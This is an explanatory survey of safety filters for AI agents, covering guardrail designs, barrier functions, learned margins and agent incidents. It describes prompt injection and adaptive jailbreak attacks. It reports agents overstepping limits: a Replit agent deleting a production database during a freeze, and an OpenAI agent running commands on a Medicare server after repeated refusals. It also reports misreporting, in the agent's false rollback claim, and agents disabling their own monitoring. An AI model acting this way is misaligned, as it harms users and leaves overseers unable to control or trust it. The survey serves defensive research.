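In these tests, the defences that stopped nearly every attack also made the agent fail more than half of the tasks it could do undefended. Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to what each defence requires the agent's model to write. A mistake in a Progent policy can let an attack through, while a mistake in a CaMeL program usually just stops the program from running, which happened in up to 68% of cases for one model.

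The drawbacks are probably smaller for current commercial agents, whose much stronger models write better programs. But stronger models don't necessarily make agents more secure. Within one family of models, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models were better at carrying out the injected instructions.

Despite its perfect score, CapLite doesn't restrict the body of a message, so an attacker could still influence what the agent tells the intended recipient. If a user asks the agent to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, CapLite has to ask for confirmation because the request doesn't include the name.

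CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, and some requirements concern the whole plan. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, translates the program into an automaton and checks it before any tool runs. This resembles the shields for reinforcement-learning agents, which also turn rules about sequences of events into an automaton. One sample rule, for an agent that handles security alerts, is

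AG(open ticket → AF(resolve or escalate ticket))

where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually on every path". If the agent opens a ticket about an incident, it must eventually resolve the ticket or pass it on. A filter on single calls can't enforce this, because the violation consists of doing nothing.

In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, since Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. In one plan, the agent disconnected a computer from the network without human approval. The rule against this only checks that the plan includes a request for approval, so it would pass a plan in which the agent requests approval and disconnects the computer without receiving it.

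### Proof before critical actions

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires something closer to a mathematical proof before an agent takes a critical action. The agent must submit the action in a fixed format. Ordinary code translates it into logic, and an SMT solver checks whether the current state, the action and a list of safety rules are consistent. If they aren't, the system blocks the action.

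In their main example, an agent may transfer up to 500 in a day. If *o* is the total so far and *a* the next transfer, the rule is

*o* + *a* ≤ 500

Suppose the agent tries to send 200, 200 and 150. A filter that compares each transfer with the limit permits all three, although their total of 550 exceeds it. The solver permits the first two and blocks the third. A second rule prevents the agent from raising the limit, because that requires a higher level of authority than the agent has.

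Wu and colleagues tested the method with five language models, using legitimate transfers and attempts to get around the limit. The method made the right decision every time. A filter that considered each action separately was right only half the time for four of the models. With a language model as the judge, accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The solver took less than a millisecond, not counting the rest of the process, and the judge took about 15 seconds. Wu and colleagues describe the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a benchmark.

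They also simulated an employee who orders an agent to smuggle confidential data out of a company's internal network. The agent may read the data inside the network, but doing so marks the session, and a marked session can't connect to the public internet. The agent obtained the data in the sixth round, spent the next six looking for a way to send it out, and gave up. This rule is stricter than Willison's because it forbids sending out confidential data even if the agent has read nothing from an attacker. The agent can still use the internet until it reads the data.

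The proof that the agent never breaks a rule is another invariance argument, and its conditions are similar to those of the theorems for cars. It holds only if the agent can act only through the checker, the translation into logic correctly describes what the action does, and nobody tampers with the rules.

The solver looks for one consistent outcome. A transfer has only one possible outcome, because the amount and the previous total determine the new total. If the logic allowed an action to have either a safe or an unsafe result, the solver could find the safe one and permit the action. A stricter check would test whether any possible result breaks a rule.

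Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can rule out only the violations that someone has written down. Unless the designer has included future obligations in the state, the solver would permit the shopping agent's contract that charges $600 on Friday, because the agent transfers nothing today.

### Undo, delay and limits on damage

Some designs allow mistakes to be corrected after the agent acts. GoEX, which Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, shows the result of an action and lets the user undo the action. They argued that a result is easier for people to judge than the code that would produce it. If an action can't be undone, the system limits the damage it can do.

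A database, for example, can hold a set of changes in a *transaction* and discard them all if something looks wrong. The hotel would then see, before the change became final, that thousands of future bookings were about to disappear. Once other people have acted on the change, undoing it is harder. If the hotel has sold some of the freed rooms to new guests, restoring the old bookings double-books those rooms. This is why Waghmare and Sufi require that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

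A system can hold back an action that can't be undone. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) divides each outside action into a preview and a commit. The agent can only propose an action, such as emailing an invoice to a certain address. A policy engine approves or rejects that exact proposal and attaches a code calculated from its contents. A separate program, the only one that can send email, recalculates the code before sending. If the agent changed the recipient after approval, the codes don't match and the email isn't sent. When SecureClaw rejects an email, it can suggest saving it as a draft for the user to approve, which replaces an irreversible action with a reversible one.

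On AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%. In runs without attacks, the agent completed 60.8% of tasks with SecureClaw, down from 70.1% without it. Ma and Schmid note that a policy that is too coarse may still approve the wrong action, for instance if it permits sending invoices to anyone in the company.

### Three layers of guarantees

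The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water.

- Before the robot observes anything, the *user layer* checks whether the plan matches the request and the care home's policies. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
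- Once the robot has sensor data, the *operational layer* checks whether the present conditions are inside the operating domain. It blocks the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor.
- While the robot moves, the *functional layer* keeps it from colliding with people or pressing too hard, using tools such as control barrier functions.

Each layer guarantees with some probability that its part of the task is safe, and the next layer relies on that guarantee. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least

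*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

or zero if this comes out negative. If each is 0.99, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least 0.97. This holds even if the failures are related, for example because the same language model works in two of the layers. It is a modest guarantee for an agent that works all day. With a 3% chance of failure per task, an agent that does 100 independent tasks has about a 95% chance of at least one failure.

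Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably. Bensalem and colleagues explain that standard statistical methods don't apply because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. They add that replacing the language model means measuring everything again.

The argument about timing is convincing. When the agent proposes to delete the old bookings, the plan can pass a check of the user's intentions, but only a look at the database would reveal the date format. The need for exactly three layers is less clear. Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that checks at three times as three hidden layers, which makes the claim hard to refute. Their functional layer also depends on equations of motion, which a database doesn't have.

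### Margins and boundaries

Most of these methods define which actions are permitted but don't measure how close an action comes to causing harm. Progent permits a message to "alice" and blocks one to "alicia", but doesn't measure how dangerous either would be. CaMeL's labels likewise determine only whether a value is trusted enough for a call.

The transfer limit does give a margin. After the agent has sent 400, it can send 100 more before it reaches the limit, and each transfer reduces the margin by a known amount. A designer could require human approval once less than 100 remained, much as a barrier function slows a car before it reaches the edge of its safe region. Wu and colleagues' solver instead permits transfers until the limit is used up. The margin also depends on a limit that somebody chose, which may have little to do with how much the account holder can afford to lose.

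A delay before an irreversible action is a safety margin measured in time. If a system waits 60 seconds before it sends an email, the user has up to 60 seconds to cancel the email. The delay helps only if somebody looks at the email and recognises the mistake in that time, so the useful margin may be much smaller.

Counting how many of Willison's three abilities an agent lacks is a cruder measure. An agent that can't access private data or communicate externally is two changes away from the dangerous combination of all three. But a user might make both changes on one settings page, and the count is the same whether the agent would gain access to a shopping list or to medical records.

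AgentSpec can express a physical margin when it controls a car. One of its rules sets a minimum following distance of 10 m when another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead. The rule does not account for speed, although whether 10 m is enough depends on how fast the car is going and how hard the vehicle in front brakes.

Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually as an agent departs from the conditions the guarantees assume. This requires a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. Such measures exist for speeds and positions, but Bensalem and colleagues say that none exists for the meanings that language models deal with. Similarity of wording is a poor substitute, because changing one character in an address can send a confidential file to a stranger, while rewriting the whole message may make no difference to safety.

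## Learned safety margins for language models, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can sometimes measure the effects of an agent's action, such as how much money a shopping agent spends or how many metres a driving agent's car is from the nearest obstacle, although they have no good way to measure how far one message is from another. In October 2025, Pandya and colleagues presented ReGuard, a safety filter that bases its margin on outcomes like these and learns to predict it from text. Other researchers have trained margins on a model's wording or internal activations, which are easier to obtain but less closely related to real harm.

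### How ReGuard predicts a margin

Most guardrails for language models check the wording of an output or the result of a single step and reject anything that looks unsafe. ReGuard requires a margin function ℓ(*s*), which gives the distance from failure when the world is in state *s*. For a driving agent, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

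ReGuard does not see *s*. It reads the same text as the agent, such as a description of the road or the contents of a web page. It is itself a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which Pandya and colleagues trained to estimate

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min{ℓ(*s*′), E[*V*(*z*′)]}, where *V*(*z*) = max over actions *a* of *Q*(*z*, *a*)

Here *z* is the text so far, *s*′ and *z*′ are the state and the text after action *a*, and E is the average over what might happen next. *Q* is roughly the smallest margin the agent will have if it takes action *a* now and then does its best to avoid failure. It is the value function from control theory, with text in place of position and speed.

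The same training produces the recovery policy, which picks the action with the highest *Q*. ReGuard permits the agent's own action if its *Q* is above zero and otherwise substitutes the recovery action.

In the driving simulation, a car moves at 10 m/s and can steer left, right or straight ahead every half second. Its turning radius is 12 m. Suppose it is heading directly for the edge of the road, 15 m away. If it goes straight for another half second, it will be 10 m from the edge but need 12 m to turn, so *Q* for going straight is −2 m. If it turns now, it will have 3 m to spare, so an accurate guard would make it turn.

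Two features of the calculation make it less strict than the version for aircraft and robots. One is that it averages over what might happen next, where a robot's filter assumes the worst. An action that is equally likely to leave the shopper $10 under budget or $2 over it has an average margin of $4, so it may pass. The other is a discount that Pandya and colleagues added because the training might not converge without it:

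*Q*(*z*, *a*) = 0.01 ℓ(*s*′) + 0.99 min{ℓ(*s*′), *V*(*z*′)}

The discounted formula gives the present margin a little weight at every step, which can hide a distant failure. If an agent will have $10 to spare for ten steps and then go $1 over budget whatever it does, the smallest margin ahead is −$1, but the formula gives about +$0.05. The discount matters little in a driving game where the car can turn within 12 m, but it could matter for an agent that signs a contract long before the payment is due.

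### A shopping cart over budget

The shopping agent has to get the cart's total under $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. In one example from Pandya and colleagues, the cart holds seven items totaling $469.89. They compared ReGuard with Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model with no safety training for this task.

| Removal | Llama 3.1 8B removes | Cart total | ReGuard removes | Cart total |
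|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $14.47 | $455.42 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $68.50 | $386.92 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $209.99 | $176.93 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $34.00 | $142.93 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $101.99 | $40.94 |

Llama's third removal made failure inevitable. Four items remained with two removals left, and even the two cheapest items cost $50.99 together, 99 cents over the budget. A guard that checked each removal separately would have missed this mistake, because every removal lowers the total. Catching it requires working out what the agent can still achieve after the removal.

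ReGuard succeeded, but its first removal was a poor one. Keeping the two cheapest items would have left a margin of $18.54. ReGuard instead removed the cheapest item, which reduced the best possible margin to $9.06 and left only one pair of items that would fit the budget. The agent was still in the safe set, but a perfect recovery policy would have kept that item.

The formula for *Q* doesn't quite fit this task. The cart starts $419.89 over budget, so the smallest margin ahead is negative whatever the agent does. Pandya and colleagues, however, counted a run as successful if it ended within budget. A designer therefore has to specify when the margin matters as well as how to measure it.

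ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, did equally well without extra training. The small model from which Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped, and GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable model may not need a special guard for a task this familiar.

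### Results in simulated driving

Driving was a better test because Pandya and colleagues could also train a guard that was given the car's true position and heading. They first let each guard drive the car by itself.

| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
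| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the guard given the true state, so it had learned most of what it needed from the text. The general-purpose models did much worse. They dated from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was run at its minimum reasoning setting, so these results don't show how well a current model would drive with more reasoning.

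ReGuard correctly identified 99% of safe actions but only 56% of unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the car took it and then failed under ReGuard's own recovery policy. In the other 44% of unsafe cases, ReGuard wrongly predicted that the car would recover. A better recovery policy might have saved the car after some of the actions counted as unsafe.

GPT-5 flagged 92% of unsafe actions, but it also flagged 98% of safe ones. The two models' percentages are not strictly comparable, because which actions counted as unsafe depended on each guard's recovery policy.

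### Guards that can only stop

Pandya and colleagues then used the guards as filters on three Llama models of different sizes. The same ReGuard worked with all three, and each model reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other text-based guard.

The comparison guard was modelled on LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for harmful text. It was trained on 200,000 driving examples, each labelled according to whether the very next step ended in failure. When it detected danger, it stopped the simulation, although a real car moving at 10 m/s can't stop instantly. Ending runs early prevented crashes, so this guard had the lowest failure rate of all. It also kept the agents in those runs from reaching the goal, and they finished no more often overall than they did without a guard.

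Adding a recovery policy to this guard hardly helped, even though one of the policies reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, because the guard triggered recovery too late. A car that starts 15 m from the road's edge and drives straight toward it is 10 m away after one step and 5 m away after two. The guard allows both steps and intervenes only when the next one would take the car over the edge. By then the car has 5 m left and needs 12 m to turn. A monitor therefore has to account for how much room its recovery action needs, which is why ReGuard learns the monitor and the recovery policy together.

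Stopping works better for many software agents. Baheri and Wei, whose filter uses a list of permitted tool calls for each situation, found that refusing a call and asking the agent again can even help it finish. In their file-system sandbox, the agent has to get confirmation before it changes a file in production, the live version of a system. A small Qwen model that kept trying to raise its own permissions first completed 3.3% of tasks without the filter and 38.7% with it, because after a refusal it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The filter also stopped an even smaller model safely, but could not give it the correct procedure, and that model never completed the task.

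Some recoveries also depend on a person. In a third experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver did the opposite of what ReGuard advised unless the advice sounded urgent. With ReGuard intervening at 72% of the steps, that driver's success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. A more cooperative driver improved from 44.9% to 64.2%. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which way to steer, so the experiment tested only its ability to persuade. The margin function rewards advice that keeps the car safe, whether the warning is honest or exaggerated.

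### Barrier functions on a model's activations

ReGuard's margin depends on measuring outcomes, which is impossible for much of what language models do. BarrierSteer, which first appeared in February 2026, instead acts on the model's internal state. As a language model writes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations* or *hidden states*, that represent the text so far. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) treat these numbers as the position of a moving system and use a barrier function to keep them out of regions associated with harmful answers.

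The researchers first run a model on many questions and answers that a person or a classifier has labelled safe or unsafe, and record its hidden states. They then train a neural network *b*(*h*) to be positive for hidden states from safe answers and negative for those from unsafe ones. They treat every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including harmless opening words. This labelling may help the network detect a harmful answer early.

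When *b* falls below zero, BarrierSteer changes the hidden state before the model continues. If *u* is the change from one token to the next, it must satisfy

∇*b*(*h*) · *u* + α*b*(*h*) ≥ 0

BarrierSteer chooses the *u* that meets this condition and is closest to the change the model was about to make. The condition is the barrier condition for a car or robot, with the hidden state in place of the physical state. BarrierSteer computes *u* from a formula, so a correction takes only 2.4 milliseconds per token on a small model. The closest earlier method has to search for a correction, which takes 191 milliseconds.

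Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four openly available models from 2023 and 2024. Nine of the attacks were types they had used in training, but with new harmful requests. A tenth, the *adaptive attack*, searches for weaknesses in the defended model, and they kept it out of the training data.

| Model | Familiar attacks, before and after | Adaptive attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
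| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time against Gemma, with a success rate that varied widely between training runs. A boundary that separates the training examples well can still have gaps that a determined attacker finds.

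Most scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but Qwen2's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Strengthening the steering on the same model, by raising α from 0.01 to 1, cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. However, the model then refused 77% of the harmless questions in a test of over-caution, up from 29%, and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. As with the cautious filter on a racing car, adding protection against unexpected conditions worsened performance under expected ones.

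Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as violence or breaches of privacy, and combined them using a smooth approximation of their lowest value. Qwen2 gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14.

BarrierSteer's theorem covers less than the one for cars. It assumes that the correction can move the hidden state freely and that the hidden state's motion from one token to the next follows a simple local approximation. It also permits a slow return to safety. With α at 0.01, the setting used for the main results, a violation has to shrink by only about 1% per token, so half of it could remain after 69 tokens. The measured results are far better than the theorem guarantees.

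Above all, the theorem concerns *b*, which the researchers learned from examples. If *b* is positive in a state that leads to harmful text, the guarantee covers the wrong set of states. Tran and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing what people mean by safety, and that it applies to hidden states, not to the text the model writes.

### Margins over text, activations and outcomes

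Researchers have also applied safety margins to text generation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) assigns each partly written answer a value, the average safety score of the full answers the model might produce from it. The model may add only tokens that keep this value above a threshold *c*. The paper proves that this filtering never lowers the expected safety and that the value never falls below *c* in any answer the filtered model writes. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, a threshold of 0.9 allows up to a one in ten chance that the finished answer is unsafe. The proof assumes the exact value is known, so errors in estimating it weaken the guarantee.

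*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) similarly uses activations to estimate which prompts will eventually lead to a harmful answer. It trains a classifier on safety datasets and uses the classifier's score as the margin. Like the calculation for a car, the method distinguishes states that are already harmful from states that are heading towards harm, but its failure set consists of things a model might say.

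Safety margins based on wording, activations and outcomes can differ for the same action. An agent asked to send a confidential file to Alice might mistakenly address it to Alicia, who works for a competitor. The outcome is bad, but nothing in the message's wording suggests harm. The model's activations may look ordinary too, since the model represents the action as what the user asked for. Conversely, a murder scene in a novel may trigger a filter on wording or activations, although writing it harms nobody.

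A shopper with a margin of $9.06 can absorb an unexpected charge of $9, but a barrier value of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any amount of money or distance. Doubling every value of *b* would not move the boundary between safe and unsafe. BarrierSteer uses the value to determine when and how strongly to intervene, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much real harm an error would cause.

Activation margins have two practical advantages: they need labelled answers instead of a simulator, and they apply to any topic the labels cover. However, BarrierSteer needs access to a model's internal workings, and a barrier trained on one model's activations doesn't transfer directly to another model. ReGuard needs only the agent's text and actions, so the same guard can supervise a model whose developer keeps its internal workings secret.

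### Barrier functions written by language models

A designer could ask a language model to write the barrier function instead of learning a margin from examples. Several research groups tried this for robots and drones in 2025. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls the results unreliable, because barrier functions that express the same requirement can produce very different behaviour.

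In the example of the car approaching a wall, the functions *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) and *h*³ are positive in the same states. But if the condition lets each function fall at a rate equal to its value, *h*³ allows the car to use up its margin only a third as fast. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, the car can hold its speed under *h* but must brake at 5.3 m/s² under *h*³. The slope of *h*³ is also zero at the edge of the safe set, which violates an assumption of the invariance theorem. A language model could write either function, and both would look reasonable to a user who had asked the car not to hit the wall.

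Wang and colleagues therefore limit the language model to choosing four settings from fixed lists, and leave the rest to a conventional model of the vehicle. The language model bases its choices on a user's description of how the car should drive, for example fast and aggressively on what seems to be a dry road. One setting is how far the car may stray from the centre line (3, 5 or 10 m), and another is whether the road is assumed to be icy, normal or dry. The other two determine how much weight the controller gives to that assumption and to its own measurements.

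The controller uses this vehicle model to estimate *p*, the probability of staying within the limit over the next several seconds. With a target of 0.9, the steering and throttle must satisfy

expected rate of change of *p* ≥ −γ(*p* − 0.9)

where γ can be the identity function or a weaker multiple of it. This is a barrier condition on a probability. If *p* is 0.98, the controller may let it fall by at most 0.08 per second. Wang and colleagues prove that if *p* starts above 0.9, its expected value stays at or above 0.9, provided the controller always meets the condition.

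The controller can also correct a user's mistake. In one test, users said that an icy road was dry, and the language models initially assumed a friction of 0.82 to 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. As the car drove, its measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and it stayed within 3 m of the centre line 94% to 100% of the time. Two other controllers given the same information by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so 23% and 21% of the time.

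The method can't make a bad starting position safe for a car. Wang and colleagues tested 108 combinations of road, settings and limits, and in 71 of them no controller had even a 30% chance of staying within the limit.

The language model's errors about friction are fairly harmless because the car can measure friction, but it can't measure how far from the centre line is acceptable. The certificate applies to whatever limit the model sets. If the model sets 10 m because the user wants an exciting ride, the certificate guarantees a high probability of staying within 10 m, even if there is a ditch 4 m away.

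This division of labour is now common. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as disturbances. If the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of error in a setting, an error of size δ disturbs the machine by at most *L*δ, and engineers already know how to handle disturbances of limited size. Du and Chan present this as a template rather than a proven result, and say the central open problem is the lack of formal stability proofs.

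The template works best when the setting is a number and a small error has a small effect. A speed target of 21 m/s instead of 20, for example, causes only a minor disturbance. The error in a wrong email address can't be measured in the same way, and a tool-using agent usually has no conventional controller beneath it to keep its files or messages stable while the model chooses an action.

### Simulators, logs and unfamiliar conditions

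ReGuard learned to drive by repeatedly crashing a simulated car. Its training for the shopping task took 150 hours on a single graphics card. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agents have no simulator that reports harm reliably. A shopping cart is easy to simulate because a computer can add up prices, but simulating a company's email is much harder because the simulator would have to predict people's reactions.

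Records of past runs can sometimes replace a simulator, as Baheri and Wei show. They built their sandbox filter from 4,000 logged runs of a careful agent that never did anything harmful. A simple filter built from the same logs gave harmful actions a probability of zero because the logs contained none. It certified the system as perfectly safe, but an adversarial agent then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action that is absent from the logs for a given situation as maximally uncertain, and blocks it if any of its possible results could lead to harm. With this filter in place, the adversarial agent caused no harm.

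Their filter also blocked an attack absent from the logs. An instruction hidden in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and email them out. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model obeyed in 31 of 39 attacked runs without the filter and in none with it.

This guarantee is statistical, but it is much closer to a theorem about the real system than anything ReGuard offers. It holds with a chosen confidence for any model behind the filter, as long as the designer's facts and lists of possible results are complete. Baheri and Wei can partly test whether facts are missing by checking whether earlier events still help predict what happens next. When they deleted the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation, the test detected the omission in four of seven cases. But passing the test doesn't prove that no fact is missing.

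A learned value function has no equivalent protection in unfamiliar conditions. ReGuard's simulated road had two obstacles in fixed positions, so its results don't show how it would perform on a different road. Its safety requirement is also set during training. Pandya and colleagues leave to future work a guard that accepts new requirements while it runs. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works toward filters that take their requirement from language.

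If nobody can write a simulator, researchers can train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of each action, and calculate the margin from its predictions. Robotics researchers already do this with camera images. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the risk of wrong predictions. In these systems, the world model predicts future states and a classifier trained on examples of failure estimates their margins, so an error in either can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. The designer can require the predicted margin to exceed a threshold above zero, which helps with small errors.

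A threshold doesn't help if the world model predicts the wrong kind of result. Suppose a world model had learned about hotel databases only from examples that store dates with the year first. It would predict that the query to delete old bookings removes only last year's records. The predicted margin would be well above the threshold, so the filter would let the agent delete next month's bookings.

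## Agent incidents and the limits of a specified safe region, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In June 2026, another agent read non-public files on an Australian government server. Both incidents are documented well enough to work out what a safety filter would have needed to prevent them.

### The deletion of a production database

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out a Replit agent that writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to production systems. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

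When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no results. Its answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not it is true. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) compare the errors of such agents with those of people in safety-critical jobs, and warn that an agent with a five-step task may complete only the first and last steps and still report completing all five.

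To block the deletion, a filter would have needed to know which database the command would reach, whether a freeze was in force and whether a person had approved the command. The target database was not obvious, because the agent reached the production database from a development environment. Baheri and Wei's filter for a file-system sandbox already uses similar facts about the state.

The failure set could be defined broadly, as any change to production during a freeze, or narrowly, as only the permanent loss of records. A filter can check for the broad kind of failure before a command runs. Under the narrow definition, Lemkin's recovery kept the project out of the failure set. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page nevertheless lists significant data loss among the reported results, and says that the agent's wrong claim about rollback delayed the recovery.

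A recovery action may have existed all along. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, including any changes to its database. An F-16's computer calculates whether a pull-up will clear the ground without asking the pilot. A software filter would similarly have to test the recovery action instead of relying on the agent's description of it. Rolling back also discards everything the user has done since the checkpoint, so restoring an older checkpoint loses more work.

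Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started building a planning-only mode in which none of the agent's permitted actions change anything. Separating the databases keeps production out of the agent's reach even if it ignores every instruction, as it was evidently able to ignore the instruction to freeze changes.

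### The breach of a Medicare portal

The second agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of its public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

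OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

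Before OpenAI's description became public, security researchers disputed whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived copies that the site itself directed visitors to a section that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI's later description fits the government's account better, since an ordinary visitor doesn't make a server carry out instructions. Still, experts with days to study the website had disagreed about whether the agent had crossed the boundary, and a filter would have had to decide that before each request.

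The most important fact about the state was what the portal's owner meant the public to see, which no program can read directly. Refusals are partial evidence of the owner's intent. Albanese said the site had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, so a filter could have counted refusals and handed control to a person after the third. This rule would also interrupt a lot of harmless research, because websites refuse requests for many reasons, including heavy traffic.

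A designer could include reading non-public files and making someone else's server run instructions in the failure set. The second is easier to catch, because the instructions have to appear in the agent's request. A list of approved websites would probably not have helped, because a list for an agent researching medical spending would obviously include an official source of health statistics.

No action could fully undo the breach. Deleting the test file could restore the server, but OpenAI's agent would still have read the other files. The remaining option was to warn the owner quickly so that it could close the gap. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The government now plans to penalise AI companies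 that fail to report such incidents rapidly.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases in which agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Filters for particular incidents are easy to design afterwards, but a general safe region would have to cover tasks that nobody has tried yet. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone can specify such a region.

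### No natural distance between digital states

A car's margin shrinks gradually, so a filter doesn't need to intervene until the car nears the edge of the safe set. But a single command can delete an entire database, so a filter that intervenes only when the margin is small would not act until the data was gone.

The obvious ways to measure distance between digital states don't track harm. Changing one digit of a patient's dose in a hospital's records can do more harm than changing 10,000 timestamps that nobody reads. Counting the steps to failure doesn't work either. If an agent has permission to delete the database, every state is one command away from failure, whether the agent is correcting a spelling mistake or has just selected the wrong table.

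Designers can address this by limiting how much each tool call can change and how often the tool can run. If a delete tool removes at most 50 records per call and runs at most once a second, emptying a table of 10,000 records takes at least 200 calls and more than three minutes, which gives a filter or a person time to step in. Barrier functions can also work again, because no single action uses up much of the margin.

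Spending caps similarly limit financial losses. An agent with a prepaid card holding $200 can't lose more than $200 through that card, and the designer doesn't need a model of shops, prices or fraud to prove it. This guarantee is stronger than the one provided by ReGuard's learned margin, which needs a simulator that reports harm.

But a cap limits only the quantity it counts. Even with the card, the agent can still accept a contract that its user has to pay for some other way. The 50 records in one call may also be the only important ones.

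### Small changes of wording

Engineers rely on small changes in a system's input causing small changes in its output. Bellay and colleagues argue that large language models lack this stability, because the sensitivity to context that makes them useful also lets a slightly different prompt lead to a very different action. An agent can produce the new wording itself, since it reads its own earlier output. It may correctly reject a forbidden action, then describe essentially the same action in other words a few steps later and take it.

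Small error rates matter more when an agent can retry. Suppose a language model checks each request and wrongly approves a forbidden one 1% of the time. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 50 versions of a forbidden request has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting at least one approved.

An unstable agent can still operate inside a safe region. The invariance theorem for barrier functions makes no assumption about what the agent proposes. A filter written in ordinary code also returns the same result for the same tool call in the same state, however the agent describes the call. Instability is mainly a problem for filters that interpret language.

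Bellay and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from research on human error, which safety engineers treat as unavoidable but manageable. Engineers train people and also change the surrounding system so that mistakes do less damage. For agents, Bellay and colleagues suggest using restricted languages for inputs and outputs so that other software can check them.

With such a language, the research agent could have asked the Medicare portal for spending by year, state and type of service. It couldn't have expressed an instruction to the server. It also couldn't have asked a reasonable question that the designer hadn't thought of, such as how spending varied with patients' ages. The proposal is plausible, but Bellay and colleagues didn't test how much useful work agents could still do.

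### Failures that nobody listed

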